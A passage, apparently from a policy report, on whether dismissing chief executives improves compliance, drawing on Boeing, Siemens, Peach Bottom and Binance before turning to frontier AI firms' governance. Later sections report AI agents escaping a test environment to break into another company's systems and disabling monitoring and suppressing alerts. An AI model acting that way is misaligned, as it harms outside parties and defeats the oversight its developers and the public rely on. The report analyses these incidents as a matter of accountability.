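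The panel blowout shows that changing the chief executive did not fix Boeing's factories, but not that it made them worse. Boeing cut thousands of jobs during the pandemic and then had to rebuild its workforce, and a supplier was responsible for the damaged rivets. Both would have caused trouble under Muilenburg too. The board replaced him with a colleague who had supervised him, although the problem seems to have been largely in how Boeing built and certified aircraft.

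Boeing also came under a growth limit in January 2024, when the Federal Aviation Administration capped production of the 737 Max at 38 a month. The agency did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. Kelly Ortberg, an outsider, replaced Calhoun in August 2024. As at Wells Fargo, any improvement in quality since then could be due to the regulator's limit or the new leader, and there has been far less time to observe it.

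### Siemens

Siemens, the German engineering company, is the favorite example of supporters of removal because it replaced far more than its chief executive. Police raided its offices in November 2006 and uncovered bribery in many countries. An FBI official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Siemens to pay fines in criminal probe* called it standard operating procedure for executives who saw bribery as a business strategy. According to WilmerHale's *Siemens Agrees to Record-Setting $800 Million in FCPA Penalties*, US prosecutors said the company had only a "paper program" against corruption. Senior managers had never clearly told staff that Siemens would rather lose business than win it illegally.

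Heinrich von Pierer, who ran Siemens until 2005 and then chaired its supervisory board, resigned in April 2007. Days later Klaus Kleinfeld, the chief executive, announced that he would leave, after the board put off renewing his contract. Neither man admitted wrongdoing, though both later paid the company to settle its claims against them. Peter Löscher, the first outsider to lead Siemens, took over in July. By his account, the company replaced about 80% of its top executives within months, 70% of the next level down and 40% of the level below that.

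Siemens's response went further than the removals at Wells Fargo or Boeing, and the history of its bribery suggests that it needed to. Prosecutors said improper payments were systemic before Germany adopted its foreign-bribery law in 1999, so the practice had already outlasted at least one change of chief executive. It depended on managers in dozens of countries who knew how to make the payments and expected their superiors to approve. Replacing Kleinfeld alone would have left nearly all of them in place.

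Siemens made many other changes in the same period. It hired hundreds of compliance staff, centralized its bank accounts and offered an amnesty to employees below senior level who disclosed what they knew. The penalties followed in December 2008. In the *Department's Sentencing Memorandum*, the Justice Department asked the court to accept guilty pleas from Siemens and its subsidiaries in Argentina, Bangladesh and Venezuela. The criminal fine was $450 million. Siemens also gave up more than $350 million in profits to the SEC and paid German authorities €596 million in two settlements, according to A&O Shearman. The total of about $1.6 billion was roughly 18% of the $8.9 billion in net income reported for that year in the SEC's complaint.

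Foley & Lardner (2008) reports that the sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of up to $2.7 billion, far more than Siemens paid, and that the plea agreements required a monitor for four years. Asked why the government had not gone after individual executives, a Justice Department official pointed to the company's full cooperation, its significant reforms and its choice of monitor. Prosecutors did charge eight former Siemens executives and agents in 2011 over bribes in Argentina. A discount that could exceed $2 billion gives a company good reason to replace its leaders, even if it doubts that this will change anyone's conduct, and equally good reason to carry out reforms that work.

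Siemens has not had another proven scandal on the scale of the first, but 100Reporters (2021) notes later corruption investigations in Brazil and China. In 2013, Siemens reported a price-fixing scheme for railway contracts to Brazil's competition authority, as one would hope a reformed company would do. The scheme dated back to the 1990s.

The best evidence would be the reports of Siemens's monitor, Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister. 100Reporters, a news organization, sued to get them. The Justice Department, Siemens and Waigel all opposed their release, according to Canadian Manufacturing, and most of the released pages were heavily redacted. The legible parts include chapter headings on punishing wrongdoing, the tone at the top and the risks from outside agents, but little evidence of whether bribery had fallen.

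If conduct did improve, the removals probably contributed more here than at the other four firms, because they included the managers who made the payments and came more than a year before the settlement and the monitor. But the firm faced the threat of prosecution in two countries from the start, and its board began to act only after the police raid. The case supports replacing several layers of management under that kind of threat, but it is weak evidence for dismissing only the chief executive.

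### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut its Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. In the company's interviews, witnesses also described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Six engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional reported them to the NRC after complaints to managers achieved nothing.

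The company first punished people at the plant, removing the plant manager, the shift superintendents and various supervisors and operators from their jobs. On 11 January 1988, Zack Pate, president of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), complained in a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He wrote that the operators and staff at other plants would conclude that the operators had been made scapegoats. He thought the problems came directly from low standards and weak accountability at headquarters, and he warned that installing one outsider as head of the nuclear division would not be enough.

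The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note in which he and his colleagues accepted "full responsibility". Sources disagree about how and when he left. Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group, says he resigned on 3 February, but the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says that he and the chairman and chief executive, James Everett, retired in March.

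#### Pressure from the rest of the industry

The nuclear companies set up INPO themselves in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It had no power to dismiss anyone. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described how it worked about two decades after Peach Bottom. A team of about 20, including staff borrowed from other companies, inspected each site every two years and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and read out every site's grade. Any executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it to the others immediately.

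The chief executives had a strong reason to care about each other's plants, because an accident at one could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. They also knew the business well enough to see through excuses. INPO had other ways to put pressure on the company that ran Peach Bottom. Pate asked the company to send his letter to the NRC, the plant's other owners and its insurer, which already required copies of INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. Ignoring him could have lost the company money and goodwill.

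Yet INPO had warned the chief executive about standards at the plant more than two years before the shutdown. It gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade, a 5, after an inspection in December 1985, but the plant kept running. INPO raised the grade to 4 after the next inspection, in autumn 1986, months before the NRC learned about the sleeping operators. The industry's pressure did not prevent the failure, and its inspectors missed the worst of it. The pressure seems to have forced out the top executives only after the NRC had closed the plant and rejected the company's first recovery plan.

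The National Commission reached a similar view about other industries, and called self-policing a supplement to government regulation. One of its examples is a voluntary SEC programme, begun in 2004, that let investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

#### What changed afterwards

Joseph Paquette became chairman, president and chief executive, and Corbin McNeill took charge of a new division responsible only for nuclear power. The company submitted a revised restart plan in April 1988, and the NRC accepted it in October. But before the two top executives left, the company had already hired 29 people from outside, put a veteran of the navy's nuclear programme in charge of the site and begun to retrain the operators.

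In August 1988 the NRC also proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the agency's largest fine ever, and fined 33 current and former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. These fines were tiny compared with the total cost of the shutdown, about $250 million for plant changes, replacement power and the company's share of the fine. The total comes from the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, which covered the vote that allowed the plant to reopen in 1989.

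The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* for June 1990 to August 1991 says that Peach Bottom was run safely and conservatively, and that control-room operators behaved professionally and responded well when equipment failed. This was a great improvement on 1987. But the plant received the middle of three ratings in five of seven areas, including operations, and the best in the other two. All seven ratings were unchanged from the previous period. Staff still made errors in routine work, such as setting valves wrongly, and the NRC found "no consistent trend" in overall performance. More than three years after the top executives left, some staff had still not fully accepted management's standards.

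The company tried lesser changes before removing its top executives, which provides a small natural test of the removals. Two senior executives responsible for the nuclear plants retired at the end of 1986, and the company reorganized their departments. A few months later, the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. The company reorganized again in October 1987 but kept mostly the same managers, and INPO was still finding problems at nearly every level at the end of the year. The NRC accepted a plan only after the chief executive and the president had left.

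That sequence is better evidence for removal than anything that happened at Wells Fargo or Boeing. It fits Pate's diagnosis that the people at the top would not admit the problem was partly theirs. Alternatively, the shutdown may have been so expensive that the company would eventually have given in under any leader, and retraining and new site managers may have produced most of the improvement in the control room. Both explanations are probably partly true. The removals may have made the company willing to accept what the NRC and INPO were telling it, while the cost of the closed plant meant it could not afford to delay.

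In 2007, guards at Peach Bottom were caught on video sleeping. The NRC proposed a $65,000 fine, Fox News reported. The incident closely resembles the earlier one, but by then the plant belonged to another company, Exelon, and the guards worked for a contractor. After twenty years and a change of owner, the plant's compliance can't reasonably be blamed on the 1988 departures or credited to them.

### Binance

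Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US laws on money laundering, sanctions and money-transfer licensing. Prosecutors said it had allowed about $900 million in trades between users in the United States and users in Iran, and the Treasury said it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions. The company agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

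Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Prosecutors, not the board, forced him out, as the plea deal required him to resign as chief executive. He was much more directly involved in the failure than Muilenburg was at Boeing, since he had put growth ahead of compliance and told staff that it was better to ask for forgiveness than permission. He paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison in 2024. The plea barred him from managing Binance until three years after a monitor was appointed, but it let him keep his majority stake.

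Richard Teng, a Binance executive and former financial regulator in Abu Dhabi and Singapore, replaced Changpeng Zhao as chief executive. The company also had to accept two outside monitors, one for the Justice Department for three years and one for the Treasury for five. Such scrutiny seems, on average, to reduce violations while it lasts, so any improvement under Teng could be due to the monitors rather than the change of leader.

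Some of the pressure on Binance eased in 2025. The SEC dropped its lawsuit against the company in May, and in October President Trump pardoned Zhao, though not the company. In December Binance made Yi He, who co-founded the exchange with Zhao and is also his partner, co-chief executive alongside Teng.

By the end of 2025 there was little public evidence on whether Binance complied better. Its monitors report to the government in private, as Waigel did at Siemens. In August 2025 Australia's financial-crime agency ordered the local Binance business to appoint an outside auditor because it had serious concerns about the business's controls against money laundering, including high staff turnover and too little oversight by senior managers. The order applied only to the Australian business and was not a finding that it had broken the law again.

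Zhao's shareholding makes this removal different from the other four. At a company with many shareholders, a dismissed chief executive loses control along with the job. Zhao lost the right to give instructions, but he still stood to gain more than anyone from a rise in Binance's profits. A successor who turns away profitable but risky customers reduces the wealth of the majority owner, who may one day be free to replace him. Courts and monitors can limit that influence for a few years. Ending it would have required Zhao to sell his shares or give his votes to someone independent.

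## How do the incentives of frontier AI developers differ?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, differ from most ordinary firms in two ways that matter for removal. Founders, or boards with close ties to them, control most of these companies, so directors may be unable to dismiss a chief executive or keep a dismissed one from returning. The companies also write many of their own safety rules and can change them. Other differences, such as wealth tied to rapid growth and harm that falls on outsiders, also exist at ordinary firms, though often on a smaller scale. AI developers have removed too few leaders to measure the effect on compliance, so how well removal would work there must be inferred from how the companies are run and from evidence on other industries.

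### Who can remove the leaders

| Developer | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which a nonprofit foundation appoints | The same people sit on most of both boards, including the chief executive |
| Anthropic | The board, where an independent trust elects four of seven directors | The founders hold most of the other votes |
| Google | The board of its parent company, Alphabet | The founders' extra votes |
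| Meta | The board, in form | The chief executive's own extra votes |
| xAI | Holders of one class of shares in its parent company, SpaceX | The chief executive controls those shares |

Elon Musk has the strongest protection against removal. His rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI before selling shares to the public in June 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, only holders of Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, can vote to remove him as chief executive or chairman. Fortune (2026) puts his share of all votes at 79%, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts it at 85.1%. He controls the Class B vote in either case.

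Meta and Alphabet also have two classes of voting shares. Founders and insiders at such companies typically get 10 or 20 votes per share, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). With ten votes per share, a founder needs only about 9% of the shares to hold half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg is both Meta's chief executive and its controlling shareholder, so he could soon replace a board that dismissed him. Alphabet's founders no longer run the company, and its board can dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive they hired, if the founders don't object. In this respect, Alphabet is the frontier developer most like an ordinary large firm.

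Anthropic divides power between its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the seven directors, and its seven co-founders, who jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But its four directors could outvote the other three to dismiss him, and the trust could replace any of the four who refused to act. Amodei also has less personal protection than Musk. He has only one of the seven votes that decide how the founders use their joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

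It is less clear whether the trust would win a dispute. Anthropic describes the trustees as insulated from any financial interest in the company, which should make them more willing to act. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the company's share prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If he is right, the trust is secure only while either the founders or the employees accept its decisions. The founders also have influence on the board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs it and sits on its nominating and governance committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic can put her on that committee because the trust's power exempts the company from some of Nasdaq's usual independence rules.

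At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General gives the foundation the sole power to appoint directors, but does not describe its power to remove them as exclusive. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, notes the same distinction. This distinction probably matters less in practice than who sits on the boards. The foundation's board consists of seven independent directors and Sam Altman, the chief executive. All but one also joined the company's board, though a second was due to step back from it within a year. The foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. If the company's board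 failed to act against him, the decision to replace its members would fall mostly to those same members.

The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before dismissing an executive. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. A dismissal that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $13 billion that it could have spent on its mission.

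### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board has tried to remove Altman once, and the attempt failed within days. On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, stepped down as chairman. Employees threatened to quit en masse, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *From Steve Jobs to Jensen Huang*. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered Altman a job leading a new AI research team if he did not return (Mathur, *When founders lose control*, 2026). By 22 November he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

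An independent review later found that the removal had followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The directors did not accuse him of breaking a law or a safety commitment, so the episode doesn't show how removal affects compliance. It does show that formal power may not be enough to make a removal last. No founder could outvote the directors, and investors had no right to overrule them. But the directors failed to keep Altman out because the staff were prepared to leave and a rich company was prepared to hire him, which could have left the board with few people to run the company.

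Investors' support seems to have made a large difference. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, resigned in 2017 after five major investors turned against him, and he did not return. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, the company's best-known investor, offered him a new job. A board that wants to remove an AI company's leader therefore probably needs the support of the main investors and enough senior researchers before it acts, but that support is hard to seek without alerting the leader.

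Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI developers, had a similar reversal in November 2026. Its co-founder Jensen Huang left as chief executive on 12 November, after the board began an investigation unrelated to the safety of AI models. He was back by 23 November, according to Scripps News' *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026). Accounts differ on whether he resigned or the board forced him out. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, an opinion column, argues that Nvidia's directors lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's had.

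These two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they would weaken deterrence if executives and directors expect similar outcomes in future. If a board removes the chief executive after 25% of discovered violations, and half of those removals are reversed within weeks, the chance of a lasting removal falls to 12.5%, which halves the expected loss in the earlier formula.

### How companies responded to the incidents of 2026

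Models from more than one developer entered outside systems without authorization during 2026. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

OpenAI then temporarily moved a quarter of its production engineers to safety work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), though Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* describes this as pausing a quarter of its production engineering projects. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says set it back against competitors (Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). It also let two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack.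 Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected California's claim that the company had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public.

OpenAI does not appear to have removed any executive because of the incidents by the end of November 2026. This is weak evidence of leniency, because most chief executives keep their jobs even in the year their company settles a federal criminal case. OpenAI had not settled anything, and investigations were still under way, so keeping its chief executive for four months is similar to what most firms do.

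The departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, could easily be mistaken for a removal. News that he was leaving came out on 10 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging its safety and research teams under a new vice president at the time. *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (PYMNTS, 2026) connects his exit with a wider change of leadership. Neither account describes it as a punishment, but a researcher who counted every senior departure in the year of a failure, as some studies of restatements do, would include him.

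OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, two of whom had helped investigate the attack. None of them was an executive, and OpenAI did not blame them for the attack. The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers called this a pretext. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with the group (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). It is unclear from the public evidence who is right. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to outside investigators, and the three researchers say this has already begun.

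Whether removing an executive is appropriate depends partly on how one describes the failure. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from managers' decisions about how to build and test them. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes the state's account. If Bonta is right, management tolerated the failure, as Wells Fargo's management tolerated fake accounts, and a new chief executive would help only by changing how the company decides when a model is safe to test.

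### What the law requires, and of whom

Legal penalties fall on AI developers more often than on their individual executives. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

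The penalties differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for a company of that size would be about $2 billion, while New York's $3 million penalty equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. The company would pay either penalty, whereas the UK and South Korean rules described earlier can penalize named executives personally.

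California has relied on older and more general laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Attorney General Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, but it might count violations in a way that produces far more.

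The other remedies Bonta seeks could matter more. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. An order to change its practices would still apply under a new chief executive, as the Federal Reserve's growth limit did at Wells Fargo. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

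Some investigators may also be looking at individuals. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and the one in Alabama appears to name Altman as well as the company. Being named in an inquiry gives an executive something to lose that the company can't take on for him, though it is still far from a personal penalty.

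### Wealth tied to rapid growth

Leaders of AI companies can own so much company stock that losing their jobs would hardly affect them financially. A dismissed founder would normally keep the shares they already owned. Dario Amodei held about 245 million Anthropic shares in September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the company's initial public offering price of $83 in November. A decision that raised the share price by 1% would have added about $200 million to his wealth, ten times the loss from removal in the earlier example.

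But a safety failure that lowered the share price by 1% would cost him just as much. Large shareholdings therefore discourage failures that investors expect to be expensive, but do little to discourage those that investors ignore or that nobody discovers until the founder has sold. Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering, so they would lose money if the price fell during that time. However, a board can cancel deferred pay after a violation, while a ban on selling shares doesn't let it cancel the shares.

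This difference is one of scale, since executives at ordinary listed companies also receive shares and founders in other industries have become as rich. Still, the difference suggests that clawbacks of salary and bonuses would have little effect on the founders of AI companies unless the clawbacks also covered their shares.

Replacing the leader would also leave much of the pressure to grow in place. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and related buildings and equipment, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the first year's bill, but it couldn't pay the rest without growing quickly. Anyone who replaced Amodei would inherit those contracts, much as a new chief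 executive at a bank can inherit its sales targets.

### Rivalry

Developers often argue that they can't be careful unless their rivals are too. OpenAI says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and it wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will similarly slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too, though it will bring in outside evaluators on its own.

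An invented example shows why rivalry could limit what removing an executive achieves. Two developers each decide whether to spend three months on safety work before training their next model. If both do, each earns 10. If only one does, it earns 4 and its rival earns 13. If neither does, each earns 8. Each company earns more by skipping the work, whatever the other does. Replacing one company's chief executive does not change these payoffs, so a successor who cares only about profit will make the same choice. If a regulator fined each company 5 for skipping the work, doing it would become the more profitable choice for both.

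Real companies don't always behave like this. OpenAI paused some of its work in September, after a public failure gave it more to lose by continuing. When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to give in to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise goes further than the prospectus does on Mowshowitz's reading, but it has not yet been tested by a rival pulling ahead. If leaders differ in how much profit they would give up for safety, removing one could make the company more or less cautious.

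AI developers may be unusual in how much they expect to lose from a short delay. Companies in other industries also face rivals, and a bank that refuses risky customers loses them to competitors. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. If such AI makes an early lead grow, a developer that spends a few months on safety work could lose much more than a few months of sales. Nobody yet knows whether it will, but leaders who believe it have a strong incentive to avoid delay.

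### Safety rules that companies write themselves

Executives can be removed for a compliance failure only if the company has broken a rule. AI developers write many of their own safety rules and can change a rule before they break it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Continuing development without adequate safeguards may not breach the new policy, but it would have breached the old one, and the board might have held executives responsible.

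A company can have good reasons to loosen its policy. It may have written the first version before it understood the risks, and keeping a promise that puts it out of business would protect nobody if less careful rivals took its place. But revisions make compliance hard to measure, because a company that loosens its rules may record fewer violations without behaving any better. A new chief executive could improve the record this way, and outsiders might give him or her credit for it.

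The same problem would affect OpenAI's proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. The company says these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows. That is sensible if an independent body decides when confidence has grown enough, but the limits may do little to restrain the company if it makes that decision itself.

Ordinary firms also write and change their own codes of conduct, but the failures researchers have studied most, such as false accounts, price-fixing and bribery, break rules the firm did not write. AI developers are subject to such rules too, and hacking into another company's computers can be a crime even if a safety policy doesn't forbid it. The difference in who writes the rules is greatest for decisions about when a model is too dangerous to train or release.

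Outside authorities can make some voluntary promises binding. When OpenAI restructured, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that its safety committee would stay with the nonprofit and could halt the release of a model. OpenAI can't abandon that commitment as easily as an internal policy. California also alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's public promises about safety are deceptive, which could make breaking a voluntary promise expensive. But companies might respond by promising less.

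### Leaders who can start a rival

A group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which the market valued at roughly $2 trillion when its shares began trading about six years later (NDTV's *Anthropic's Shares Soar 34% On Market Debut, Valuation Hits $2 Trillion*). OpenAI did not remove them over a compliance failure, but they showed that people with the right skills and reputation can raise the money to compete with their former employer.

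A reckless leader removed from one AI laboratory might soon run another, with their most loyal colleagues and none of the first company's controls, which adds to the risk that removal only moves the problem to another firm. The prospect of starting a new company also makes executives less afraid of removal, and makes boards more reluctant to remove them for fear of creating a competitor.

Starting a rival has probably become harder since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. The size of OpenAI's computing commitments suggests how much a newcomer would now have to spend to catch up. A dismissed leader might find it easier to join an existing developer, as Altman could have done at Microsoft. Ordinary firms whose success depends on a few well-known people run the same risk. Steve Jobs, for instance, founded a new computer company after losing his role at Apple. The risk is much smaller at a railway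 or a chemical company, where a departing chief executive can't take the assets along.

### Harm to outsiders

People with no connection to an AI developer may bear most of the harm when its models fail. In July the immediate victim was another company, and the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists call such harm an externality. Shareholders have less reason to demand that someone be fired over it, because it does not reduce their profits.

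Polluters also harm people outside the company, so research on them gives a rough idea of how boards might react to AI incidents. Lel found that boards rarely dismissed chief executives over environmental enforcement, while Beneish and colleagues found that they often did so over deliberate misreporting. Misreporting deceives the shareholders who elect the board, whereas pollution mostly hurts other people. Many environmental violations are also minor or unintended, so who is harmed doesn't entirely explain the difference. The difference still suggests that boards will act less often over an AI incident that harms outsiders than over one that misleads investors.

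OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors have to consider people affected by the company as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. This gives them more freedom than most boards have to remove a profitable but reckless leader. But under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's general duty, so members of the public who suffer harm can't use that duty to force a board to act.

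Few other industries could cause harm on the scale that frontier AI might. Anthropic has warned that AI could kill up to 8 billion people. Fines and dismissals would achieve nothing after such a disaster, and a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If the risk is close to that large, removing executives can be useful only after smaller failures, while there is still time to learn from them. Boards would have to react to warnings and near misses, but the studies in earlier sections mostly show them reacting to public penalties and scandals.

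### Reliance on self-disclosure

Outsiders depend heavily on AI developers to report their own failures. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) describes the report OpenAI published on what had gone wrong before the attack. OpenAI has also been notifying other organizations that its agents affected. METR and Redwood Research could examine its records because OpenAI let them. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for the company's first report on its progress under the restructuring, and published a list of what the report should contain. Bonta claims that nobody knows the extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open enough about them.

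Ordinary firms also discover many of their own failures, as the GAO's figures on restatements showed. But listed companies must have their accounts audited, and inspectors can visit a factory or a bank uninvited. A frontier developer runs its most important tests on its own computers, often with unreleased models. A hacked company may notice the intrusion but may not be able to tell whose model was responsible. If a dangerous test happens to cause no harm, there is no victim to report it.

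A developer may also fail to report an incident because it doesn't know the incident happened. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The detection rate could therefore fall even if managers were as careful as before. If a company changed its chief executive at about the same time, fewer recorded incidents might reflect either better control or models that had become better at avoiding notice.

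Disclosure can also help a developer's opponents in court. In the California lawsuit, Bonta used OpenAI's own reports about disabled monitoring and weaker supervision as evidence. A state can hardly ignore evidence that a company has published, but other developers can see that OpenAI's reports were used against it. Threatening to remove their leaders would make them more tempted to stay silent, as it does elsewhere. The danger is greater for AI developers because fewer outsiders have the access needed to find a concealed failure. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could reduce it, provided that they can see internal tests without asking first and can report to someone other than the chief executive.
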